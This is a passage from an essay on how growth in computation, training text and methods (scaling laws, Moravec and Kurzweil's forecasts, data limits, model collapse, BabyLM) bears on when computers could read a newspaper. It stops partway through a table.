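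According to *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the best Go programs of the 1990s relied on handwritten knowledge, and some of them gained nothing from a faster processor. In the late 2000s programmers adopted a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which could use the extra speed, and after that each doubling of speed improved Go programs by a roughly constant amount too. More computing power had seemed unhelpful for years because the earlier programs had no way to use it. FRUMP likewise had no way to use more computing power to understand the news.

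### A billion words of practice

In chess, most of the computation in these figures happens during the game. For language, researchers first asked what a program gains by learning from more text.

In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft tested the effect of more training data on a small part of reading: choosing the right word from a set that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". They made examples by hiding the word in edited text. They trained five learning methods on up to a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, a thousand times more than anyone had used for the task before, and tested the resulting programs on a million words from the Wall Street Journal.

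Accuracy was still rising at a billion words, and each tenfold increase in text added about as much accuracy as the last. Banko and Brill suggested that researchers might do better to spend less time on algorithms and more on collecting text. The capacity-growth argument had lacked this kind of result in 1997. But accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so these gains must eventually shrink too. A program can also learn where "than" belongs without knowing what the writer is comparing.

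### A formula for the loss

Language models made it possible to measure the effect over a much wider range. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They summarized the results in a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to the size of the model and the amount of data:

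*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

- *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next.
- *A*/*N*^*a* is the extra loss that comes from the network's limited size.
- *B*/*D*^*b* is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.
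- *A* and *B* set how large the two extra losses are, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how fast they shrink.

The published values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. The researchers used natural logarithms, so one unit of loss is 1.44 bits, and the floor of 1.69 is about 2.4 bits per token. To test their conclusions, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Most of this is the floor, and the limited amount of text adds about twice as much as the limited size of the network.

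To halve the data term, developers need about 12 times as much text (2^(1/0.28)). If the amount of text triples every year, the term falls by about 26 percent a year (3^(−0.28) is about 0.74) and halves in a little over two years. After ten years, developers would be using 59,000 times as much text, and about 5 percent of the original term would be left.

This is the strongest form of the capacity-growth argument. Exponential growth in text gives steady progress by itself, without a theory of what understanding is or new ideas about programming, as long as enough text exists.

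Improvement also requires larger networks, since more text doesn't change the term for network size. Halving that term takes 7.7 times as many parameters. Training takes roughly 6*ND* operations for *N* parameters and *D* tokens, so halving both terms takes about 90 times the computation. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from three separate analyses that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion, which led to a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget, so Microsoft AI's much higher ratio doesn't contradict it.

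Each twelvefold increase in text achieves the same proportion of the improvement still possible, so the gains shrink. In the example, the first increase lowers the loss by about 0.08, the next by 0.04 and the one after that by 0.02. In chess, by contrast, every tenfold increase in computing power has added roughly the same number of points.

### How certain the exponent is

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the formula without access to the original data. They recovered 240 of the training runs from a published graph, working out each loss from the colour of its dot, and found that the published values fitted them badly. This was partly because the original researchers had rounded the exponent *b* from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term 13 percent too large at 100 billion tokens. The more serious problem was that their fitting program averaged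 the errors instead of adding them, so it stopped before finding the best values. One of the researchers who led the original study confirmed this.

The new fit gave *b* = 0.366 and a higher floor of 1.82. With this exponent, halving the data term takes only 6.7 times as much text, but the higher floor leaves less to gain. At 15 trillion tokens, the data term would be about 0.08 with the original values and 0.03 with the new ones, though both figures extrapolate far beyond the 500 billion tokens of the experiments.

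Later work has questioned the formula itself. Because it adds the two terms, it implies that doubling the text lowers the loss of a small network by exactly as much as that of a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this isn't so, and that increasing both together helps more than the formula allows. They proposed another version:

*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*)^*k*

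If *k* is 1, the new formula is the same as the old one. Fitting it to two large sets of training runs gave values of *k* between 0.31 and 0.45. In one set, the average error in predicting the loss of models beyond the fitted range fell from 5.2 percent to 0.7 percent, but in the other it fell only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent. On the original Chinchilla measurements, the new formula did no better than the old one. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also found signs of an interaction between size and data in separate training runs. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) argues that the 2022 formula generally fits poorly and has no theoretical basis.

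Even with the old formula, the exponent depends on which runs researchers fit. Videau and colleagues got 0.24 on one set and 0.31 on the other. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports 0.874 for models trained on Cosmopedia, a collection of computer-generated text.

| Estimate | Exponent *b* | Text needed to halve the data term | Yearly fall if text triples |
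|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.28 | 12 times | 26% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.366 | 6.7 times | 33% |
| Videau and colleagues, first set | 0.24 | 18 times | 23% |
| Videau and colleagues, second set | 0.31 | 9.4 times | 29% |
| Cosmopedia | 0.874 | 2.2 times | 62% |

The exponent is evidently not a constant of language. The improvement also depends on whether the text is new. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that the value of training on the same text again depends on the size of the model and the amount of text, so developers can't simply count a second pass as new data.

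The floor is even less certain than the exponent. When Videau and colleagues switched to their own formula, *E* dropped from 0.45 to 0.03 on one set of runs and from 1.75 to 1.14 on the other. None of their models was large enough to show where the loss stops falling, so a low floor with slow progress fits the data about as well as a high floor with fast progress, and they don't conclude that the loss could fall almost to zero. For a very large network, their formula implies that halving the part of the loss due to limited data takes 35 to 76 times as much text, depending on the set of runs. That is much more than in the table, but the lower floor also leaves more loss to remove.

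*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found estimates of this kind hard to reproduce, though the paper's own experiments suggest that careful tuning helps. The general pattern is much better established than any of the numbers. Loss falls smoothly as text and networks grow, and each further improvement takes more data and computation than the last.

### From lower loss to better reading

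Loss measures how well a model predicts text, so we still need to connect it to answering questions. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model trained with about the same amount of computation. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, four times as many as Chinchilla, but had learned from only about a quarter as much text.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---:|---:|
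| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Middle-school reading questions (RACE-m) | 75.1% | 86.8% |
| High-school reading questions (RACE-h) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| 57 academic subjects (MMLU) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| Average of 62 varied tasks (BIG-bench) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Chinchilla's loss on a large sample of web pages was only about 3.5 percent lower than Gopher's, but it made over a third fewer mistakes on the high-school reading questions. Small differences in loss can evidently matter a lot, perhaps because most tokens are easy for both models and the rest depend more on following the text. Scores improved least on the test most like the training task, guessing the last word of a passage.

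Two models aren't enough to show the shape of the whole curve, and these two differed in more than the amount of training text. Chinchilla was also smaller, and its developers used a different training algorithm. Its larger training set was also more likely to include some of the test material. The researchers considered this a particular risk when comparing losses, and gave more weight to tests such as MMLU and BIG-bench.

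Progress was also uneven. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of the 62 BIG-bench tasks, including one about "crash blossoms", newspaper headlines that are easy to misread, such as "Police help dog bite victim". A drop on a single task may be chance, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee improvement on every kind of question. The scores were also hard to predict. Forecasters' average prediction for the best MMLU score in June 2023 was 63.4 percent, and Chinchilla beat it more than a year early.

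### Smooth progress and sudden jumps

A score can jump while the underlying ability improves steadily. Computers' chess ratings had been rising for decades before 1997, but many people noticed only when a computer beat the world champion. A program rated 400 points below the champion should score about 9 percent against him, and one rated 400 points above him should score about 91 percent. A program that gains 50 points a year would take 16 years to go from the lower rating to the higher one. Someone who looks only at whether the computer can win a match would see no progress for years and then a sudden success.

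Reading tests that give no credit for partly correct answers can also make gradual improvement look like a sharp rise. Suppose a question about Mr. Hug takes ten inferences, and any mistake makes the answer wrong. If the mistakes are independent, a model that gets each inference right 80 percent of the time answers the question correctly only 11 percent of the time. A model that gets each inference right 90 percent of the time answers correctly 35 percent of the time, and one that gets each right 99 percent of the time answers correctly 90 percent of the time.

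Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of the sudden abilities reported in language models resulted from how researchers scored the models. In their tests, the ability to do arithmetic seemed to appear abruptly as GPT-3 models got larger if only completely correct answers counted. When they measured how many digits were wrong, the same models improved smoothly with size.

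Some jumps may still be real. A model either has or hasn't learned that pantyhose replaced girdles, so its answer to a question about that may change from wrong to right quite suddenly. It will learn other facts at other points in training, depending on how rare they are, so its average score over thousands of questions can rise smoothly even if individual answers change abruptly. The average is then fairly predictable, but it is little help in predicting when a model will be able to answer a particular question about a particular article.

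### More computation for each answer

Developers can also use more computation when a model answers a question, as chess programs do when they search. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, searching with 400 simulations a move added 693 points to AlphaZero's rating. Going from one simulation to 400 takes between eight and nine doublings, so each doubling added about 80 points on average, close to the figures for conventional programs.

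A language model can use more computation by writing out its reasoning before it answers. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, or about 64 billion for a model the size of Kimi K2. If the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a ten-token answer, it uses about 500 times as much computation as answering at once. The model predicts each new token from text that includes its earlier reasoning, so it can work out an intermediate result and then use it.

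This should help with some of McCarthy's questions more than others. A model could work out by reasoning whether the elevator car would have crushed Mr. Hug if he had been standing up. But reasoning can't supply facts the model lacks, which limited DeepSeek's smaller model.

Another method is to have the model answer the same question several times and take the most common answer. If it is right 60 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, a majority of five answers is right 68 percent of the time. In practice, a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. If it answers a yes-or-no question correctly only 40 percent of the time, taking a majority of five lowers that to 32 percent.

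## How storage, computation and usable text have grown

If each doubling of text or computation improves a program by a fairly steady amount, then when computers will be able to read depends on how fast text and computation double. Moravec and Kurzweil both made forecasts in the 1990s by extending past growth.

### Moravec's forecast

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina's work is simple compared with the rest of the brain's, and robots already had programs that did something similar. He measured computing power in MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

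1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS.

For memory, he counted 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and assigned one byte to each. That makes 100 million megabytes, about 800,000 times the billion bits that Turing had allowed for conversation.

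The third step is the weakest. Moravec put the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, only 1,000 times as many. If he had scaled by neurons instead of volume, he would have put the brain at a million MIPS, less than his figure for Deep Blue.

Moravec used Deep Blue to check his estimate. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine a chess position, so at 200 million positions a second Deep Blue did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, or about 3 percent of a brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply 3 percent of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But nobody had measured this share, and the same reasoning would have worked nearly as well for 1 percent or 10 percent. Playing at Kasparov's level also turned out not to need 3 million MIPS. A modern program could have done it on a 1994 personal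 computer, and by Moravec's account the computers available to AI programs that year ran at about 30 MIPS.

Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. He expected the biggest supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2008, but thought nobody would devote a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to work any person can do. Starting from the 500 MIPS of 1998, a computer would need between 17 and 18 doublings. That would take until about 2016 if speed doubled every year, as he observed in the late 1990s, or until about 2033 if it doubled every two years, as in the postwar decades.

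Hans Moravec wrote in *ROBOT* (1998) that computers would start to match people in "more common skills" as general-purpose machines became more powerful than Deep Blue. He compared progress to a flood rising over a landscape. It had already covered arithmetic and had reached chess in the foothills. The peaks were walking, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, which he expected it to cover within half a century. He thought machines would converse on any subject as intelligently as any person only after that.

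Moravec also had an explanation for why chess came first. From 1960 to 1990, he wrote, most AI programs ran on computers of about 1 MIPS, because researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Chess was the main exception, since computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. On this account, language programs were behind partly because they had little computing power. This doesn't explain FRUMP's failures, though, because its computer was idle most of the time.

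His account of how extra power changes programming is more convincing. At 1 MIPS, the best programs were carefully written by hand. At around 100 MIPS, programs had so many parameters that learning them from data worked better than setting them by hand. For example, the first good programs for reading print relied on handmade descriptions of letter shapes, and later ones learned the shapes from examples. Sphinx II, a speech recognizer from 1992, learned from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by volunteers.

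### Kurzweil's chessboard

In *The age of spiritual machines* (2000, first published in 1999), Kurzweil retold the legend in which the inventor of chess asks the emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. After 32 squares he has about 4 billion grains, roughly a large field's worth, but the full board would take more rice than the Earth could grow. Kurzweil counted about 32 doublings in the speed and capacity of computers since the 1940s, so computers were just entering the second half of the board.

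He had used the same story in a 1995 talk, later published as *Turing's Prophecy* (2001). In it he said a dollar bought 16,000 times as much computer memory as twenty years earlier, a doubling about every 17 months. He estimated the brain's power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. His estimate was 200 times Moravec's, and he expected an ordinary personal computer to reach it by 2020.

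In the 1995 talk, which he gave as if looking back from 2030, Kurzweil described a 1998 product that answered spoken questions about the content of documents. An undated essay from Kurzweil Technologies, written before the end of the twentieth century, was more cautious. It predicted that computers would read and understand a newspaper in the first half of the twenty-first century, and said this was about as hard as passing the Turing test. According to the publisher's description of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, computers would have read all the world's literature by about 2030.

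| | Moravec | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Power of a brain, per second | 10¹⁴ instructions | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations |
| How he estimated it | From the retina and robot vision | From the number of connections |
| When cheap computers would match it | Before 2030 | 2020 |
| What would follow | Common skills, with the hardest by about 2050 | All the world's literature read by about 2030 |

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that in 1990 Kurzweil correctly predicted that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000. He later rated 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as entirely correct. Some independent estimates of his accuracy are much lower, and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* found that scoring his predictions was difficult and contentious.

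### How the forecasts turned out

Moravec was roughly right about processing power. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, can do some 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, close to his figure of 100 trillion instructions. That is about 1/250 of Kurzweil's estimate for the brain, though the card runs several times faster with less precise arithmetic.

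Memory has grown more slowly than speed. Moravec thought computers would go on having about one megabyte for each MIPS, as they had throughout their history. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of its own memory, about a three-thousandth of what that ratio implies for its speed. A forecast based on memory would therefore have given a much later date than one based on speed.

Language models began to answer most ordinary questions about a news story around 2020, when GPT-3 got 21 of the questions about Mr. Hug right. That is more than twenty years after Kurzweil's imaginary product and somewhat earlier than Moravec's flood would suggest. The order was also different, since by the early 2020s programs could talk about almost any subject while robots still couldn't do most housework.

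Neither forecast was entirely right about the method. Kurzweil expected researchers to finish scanning a human brain in detail by 2029 and to copy its organization. Moravec came closer, expecting large computers at a factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones in robots, to learn from big training sets and then pass on copies of the results. But that approach undermines his belief that nobody would waste a supercomputer on human skills, because a company that can sell millions of copies can afford to train the original on very expensive machines.

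Training also took far more computation than Moravec's estimate of the brain suggests. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens took about 3 × 10²³ operations. A brain working at Moravec's rate would need about a century to do the same. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take the same brain about 160,000 years.

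### Growth since 2020

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* and its page *AI scaling* give recent growth rates for computation. The investment firm BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents Epoch's figures for the text used to train notable language models. These training sets grew by 260 percent a year over fifteen years, multiplying in size by 3.6 each year.

| What grew | Growth per year | Doubling time |
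|---|---:|---:|
| Computation used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times | 6.6 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Performance of AI chips per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 times | 1.7 years |
| Training text | 3.6 times | 6.5 months |

Epoch's range for the first figure is four to six times a year. Most of this growth comes from increased spending. Multiplying the 3.5-fold rise in cost by the 1.49-fold rise in computation per dollar gives 5.2, very close to the measured growth in computation. Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated how much computation a fixed amount of money would buy. That amount now grows more slowly than Moravec observed in the late 1990s.

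The difference matters because spending can't grow this fast for long. At 3.5 times a year, it would rise more than 250,000-fold in a decade. If spending stopped growing while chips kept improving at the recent rate, a thousandfold increase in computation would take about 17 years instead of a little over four.

Training text may already be growing more slowly than the table suggests. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion in 2026, an increase by a factor of about 2.2 a year on average. This compares only two models, and the trend might be different for some of the most capable ones, whose developers haven't published the numbers.

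### Whether storage was ever the obstacle

The text GPT-3 trained on comes to about 1.35 terabytes, at 4.5 bytes a token. A gigabyte of hard disk space cost roughly $100 in 1997, ten cents in 2009 and two cents in the early 2020s.

| Year | Disk space for GPT-3's training text | Programs reading an ordinary news story |
|---|---:|---|
| 1997 | About $135,000 | Could not answer ordinary questions about it |
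| 2009 | About $135 | Still could not |
| 2020 | About $27 | GPT-3 answered most of McCarthy's questions |

IBM could have afforded the disks in 1997, since they would have cost less than a fifth of the $700,000 prize that Deep Blue won. By 2009 a student could have afforded them, but GPT-3 did not appear until eleven years later. Disk prices fell about a thousandfold in the twelve years before 2009 and only about fivefold in the thirteen years after, so computers became able to read after the fall in prices had slowed.

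Computation was a much larger obstacle. Moravec wrote that the most powerful supercomputers of 1998 did a trillion calculations a second and had up to a trillion bytes of memory. One of them could have held about three-quarters of GPT-3's training text in main memory, but would have needed about 10,000 years to train the network.

Usable text may also have been scarce. Steve Lawrence and Lee Giles estimated in 1999 that the public web contained about 6 terabytes of text. That is more than four times what GPT-3 trained on, but OpenAI kept only a little over 1 percent, by size, of the web data it collected for GPT-3. The same fraction of the 1999 web would have been about 17 billion tokens. Some of what OpenAI discarded was duplicated across repeated copies of the web, so the 1999 web might have had more usable text than that.

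Storage had been a more serious limit in earlier decades. FRUMP's main memory could not have held even one day of news. But the capacity-growth argument holds only if computers in 1997 lacked storage or computation, and of the two, only computation fell far short of what was needed.

### Better methods

A method that needed less computation would also have shortened those 10,000 years of training. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI examined more than 200 language model results from between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of five to 14 months.

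If the computation needed halves every eight months, the central estimate, it falls by a factor of about 33,000 over ten years. The factor is about 380 if halving takes 14 months and about 17 million if it takes five. Hardware and spending also increase computation fivefold a year, so the central estimate implies that developers' effective computation grows about 14-fold a year, with a range of roughly nine-fold to 26-fold.

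In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues questioned the usual interpretation of this estimate. The earlier work implied a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. The individual improvements they tested on small models accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and improvements reported by others added less than another tenfold. Most of the rest seemed to come from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network, with transformers. An LSTM passes a summary of fixed size from one word to the next, while a transformer can refer back directly to earlier words. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage increased with the amount of computation.

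If so, progress can't be divided neatly into hardware and methods. Someone who invented the transformer in 1997 would have had to test it on small networks, where its advantage is much smaller, and might reasonably have given up on it. Fast hardware made the transformer worth using, as it did with Monte Carlo tree search in Go.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into programs, which helps at first, but that general methods able to use more computation eventually do better. The lesson is bitter because researchers would like their understanding of the subject to matter more. Sutton based his argument on the history of fields including chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thought two methods, search and learning, could use almost unlimited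 computation.

The history of reading programs fits Sutton's claim well. Cyc's staff spent well over a thousand person-years writing down common sense, but a network trained to guess the next word later answered questions about ordinary text better than Cyc did. Sutton's claim is more modest than the capacity-growth argument, though. He thought that computation favours certain methods, which somebody still has to find.

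Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, replied within days. He pointed out that people had put much ingenuity into the methods Sutton praised. For example, researchers designed image-recognition networks to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in a photograph, instead of leaving them to learn this. Brooks also objected that such systems need enormous numbers of examples, and that growth in computing power was slowing.

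Sutton can answer the first objection by distinguishing knowledge about the subject from knowledge about how to learn. The transformer's designers didn't need to know anything about elevators or girdles. The objection about data is harder to answer, because AlphaZero's computers could produce its examples, while GPT-3 needed text written by people who already understood the world well enough to describe it. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton himself said that language models use a great deal of computation but also take in a lot of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

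### How much text there is

The premise that capacity grows exponentially is therefore weaker for text than for computation, because people write only so much, while companies can build more chips. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public text written by people was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to start using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if they trained small models on unusually large amounts of text.

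DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens are about a ninth of that stock. If training sets keep growing 3.6-fold a year, one will reach 300 trillion tokens in less than two years; at the slower rate of 2.2-fold, it will take nearly three. Even if the stock is really 1,000 trillion tokens, a training set will reach it in under three years at the faster rate. Repeated doubling supported the capacity-growth argument earlier, because even a large mistake about the capacity needed changed the date only a little. The same holds for a large mistake about the supply of text, so doubling now also weakens the argument.

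In 2022 an earlier version of the Epoch study predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026. The researchers revised that date partly because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be about as useful as books and edited articles, and partly because networks can learn from the same text more than once. The 300 trillion figure already allows for several passes, so developers can't count on more repetition to raise it much.

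The estimate also leaves out private messages and other text that isn't on the public web, though large companies hold some of it. Public text can become unavailable too. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training on its articles, and many websites have since stated that programs may not collect their text for training. Developers may have to pay to use news articles.

### Reading the same text again

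In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured how much it helps to repeat training text, in about 400 training runs on limited amounts of text. Up to four passes through the same text were almost as good as the same amount of new text. After that, each pass helped less, and by about 40 passes, more repetition barely helped.

A stock of 25 trillion tokens could therefore be roughly as useful as one of 100 trillion. This fourfold gain is only two doublings, or about a year's growth at the rate of the past fifteen years.

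### Text written by computers

Language models can produce as much new text as anyone wants, but the text may omit what was rare in the original. Suppose one sentence in a million mentions that pantyhose ruined the market for girdles, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly generates a million sentences. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions it. In that case, a second model trained only on those sentences cannot learn the fact, and a third trained on the second's output will have lost other facts as well.

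Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found this kind of decline in experiments published in 2024 and called it model collapse. They trained a series of language models, each on the output of the one before. Rare material disappeared first. In one example, a passage about medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits by the ninth generation.

Developers don't usually work this way. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that the decline stopped if each new model trained on the original human text as well as the generated text. Generated text can also help by presenting existing information more often or more clearly, as the rewritten Wikipedia articles did for the small model Monad. But a model can't learn about a robbery from generated text if the robbery appears in neither that text nor its sources.

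### Problems with answers that can be checked

Generated material is more valuable when a program can check whether it is correct. In January 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model that improved its reasoning without training on worked solutions written by people. DeepSeek started with a model already trained on ordinary text, then trained it further by having it attempt problems, mainly in mathematics and programming.

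1. The model writes several different answers to the same problem.
2. A simple program checks them. In mathematics it compares the final result with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on a set of tests.
3. Each answer gets a reward, and training compares that reward with the average for the group.
4. Training makes the tokens in the better answers more probable and those in the worse answers less probable.

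Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a problem. Four are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model can't learn from them, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard.

R1-Zero went from 15.6 percent correct to 71 percent on problems from a mathematics competition for American high-school students. As with AlphaZero, more computation produced more training data, and the model could get better than the examples it started with. Mathematics and programming resemble chess because the problem statement determines which answers are correct.

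Reporting a new event is different because reasoning from earlier newspapers could not have revealed that robbers would push Mr. Hug down an elevator shaft, or that he would survive. A model could write a thousand consistent reports of robberies in Brooklyn, and a program could check their grammar and arithmetic, but only somebody with information from Brooklyn could tell whether any of them was true.

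Reading such a report falls in between. Developers can turn part of it into checkable problems by hiding a fact that the article states, such as Mr. Hug's address, and testing whether the model can find it. This trains the model to follow what the reporter wrote. It doesn't help as much with the robbers' motives, because McCarthy accepted four different answers and comparing the model's answer with a single stored one would reject the other three. A second language model can mark the answers instead, but if it shares the first one's mistaken ideas about people, training will reinforce them.

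A model can be tested on its predictions, such as who will win an election, but the results arrive only as fast as events happen. More computing power can speed up chess games, of which AlphaZero played 44 million in nine hours, but it can't make elections happen sooner.

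## How people learn language and chess from far less data

A twelve-year-old who reads well could answer most of McCarthy's questions about Mr. Hug after encountering only a tiny fraction of the text that a language model trains on. So reading a newspaper can't in itself require trillions of tokens. Much of the apparent requirement must exist because of how current models learn, or because children also learn from things other than words.

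### The words a child meets

Children encounter about 3 to 7 million words a year, according to studies cited in *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Over twelve years that adds up to 36 to 84 million, which the researchers round up to 100 million. Most of these words are speech. In 1988 Richard Anderson and his colleagues reported that a typical American fifth-grader read about 600,000 words a year outside school, though the keenest readers read more than 4 million.

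How many times more words a language model trains on than a person encounters depends on the person and the model. A well-read adult may have encountered as many as a billion words.

| Words a person has met | In tokens | 15 trillion tokens are | 33 trillion tokens are |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 36 million (low estimate at age 12) | 48 million | 310,000 times as many | 690,000 times as many |
| 100 million (high estimate at age 12) | 130 million | 110,000 times | 250,000 times |
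| 1 billion (well-read adult) | 1.3 billion | 11,000 times | 25,000 times |

### Training a model on a childhood's worth of words

BabyLM is a yearly competition to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) announced the first round, with one track limited to 100 million words and another to 10 million. The organizers supply a collection of text, though entrants may use their own if it is no larger. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the current collection, which has 28.4 million words of adults talking to children, 25.5 million from children's stories, 21.8 million from film subtitles and 15.3 million from a simplified version of Wikipedia. Most of the rest is conversation between adults. The collection contains no news.

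In 2023 entrants could train on the text as many times as they liked. The winner of both tracks, ELC-BERT, went through the 100 million words more than 450 times and the 10 million words more than 2,000 times, which is very different from how children learn language. When Wilcox and colleagues retrained it with only 20 passes, its scores fell slightly, to about the level of the other leading entries. Since 2025 the organizers have ranked only models trained with the equivalent of ten passes or fewer.

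One of the main tests is the set of sentence pairs that Zhang and colleagues used to measure grammar. Another is a group of language-understanding tasks, such as deciding whether "Three tall boys are playing soccer" implies "Some boys play sports". These are the 2023 scores out of 100:

| Model | Training text | Sentence pairs | Understanding tasks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ELC-BERT, smaller track | 10 million words | 80 | 74 |
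| ELC-BERT, larger track | 100 million words | 85 | 78 |
| RoBERTa | About 30 billion words | 87 | 79 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2 trillion tokens | 84 | 84 |

RoBERTa was trained on 300 times as much text as the larger ELC-BERT model and scored only slightly better. Llama 2's lead on the understanding tasks is hard to interpret because the organizers gave the other models extra training for each task but gave Llama 2 only a few examples to imitate.

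Like RoBERTa, ELC-BERT learned by filling in hidden words. It also kept a word's position separate from its content, which may make grammatical roles easier to learn. Many entrants tried a curriculum that moved from simple sentences to harder ones, as a child might, but this helped very little.

Progress since then has been uneven. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned both by filling in hidden words and by predicting the next one. In 2025 no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the versions of GPT-BERT that the organizers had trained for comparison. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that the best entry scored 58.4 on that year's language tests and the best GPT-BERT scored 63.0. The winner of the smaller track beat GPT-BERT by 58.3 to 57.3, with a method that hid words more often if the model predicted them poorly. The tests had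 changed since 2023, so these scores aren't comparable with those in the table. The 2026 round adds Dutch and Chinese, and its workshop is due at the end of October. A separate contest for Chinese has drawn 18 teams, according to *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026).

### What the small models miss

The models do much worse on knowledge of the world. One test gives a model a short description and two possible statements about it. For example, if a piano is in front of Ali and he turns left, the piano should now be on his right. Most twelve-year-olds know this. Guessing would score 50 percent, and the 2025 models mostly scored between 50 and 54. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats this test as supplementary because its results seem noisy. One 2025 entry reported a gain of about 20 percent on the test from splitting words into meaningful parts,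 such as stems and endings.

Another test describes objects being put into boxes and taken out, then asks what a box contains. This resembles McCarthy's question about who had the money at the end of the robbery. One of the organizers' models scored 28 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing among the five answers.

Models trained on 100 million words also did much worse than children at judging whether speakers follow the ordinary conventions of conversation. They were weakest on the convention that a speaker gives as much information as the listener needs. McCarthy relied on this convention when he concluded that Mr. Hug was probably alone at first.

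Researchers also can't simply ask these models McCarthy's questions. Larger language models can learn a new task from instructions or examples in a prompt, but Charpentier and colleagues found that this ability did not develop reliably in models trained on so little data. They cite earlier work in which the parts of a network that support this ability formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, about 20 to 40 childhoods' worth of language.

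### How much a person stores

In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimated how much an adult has learned about English. For each level of the language, they counted the bits needed to pick out what English speakers know from the possibilities a learner starts with.

| What the learner knows | Basis of the estimate | Bits |
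|---|---|---:|
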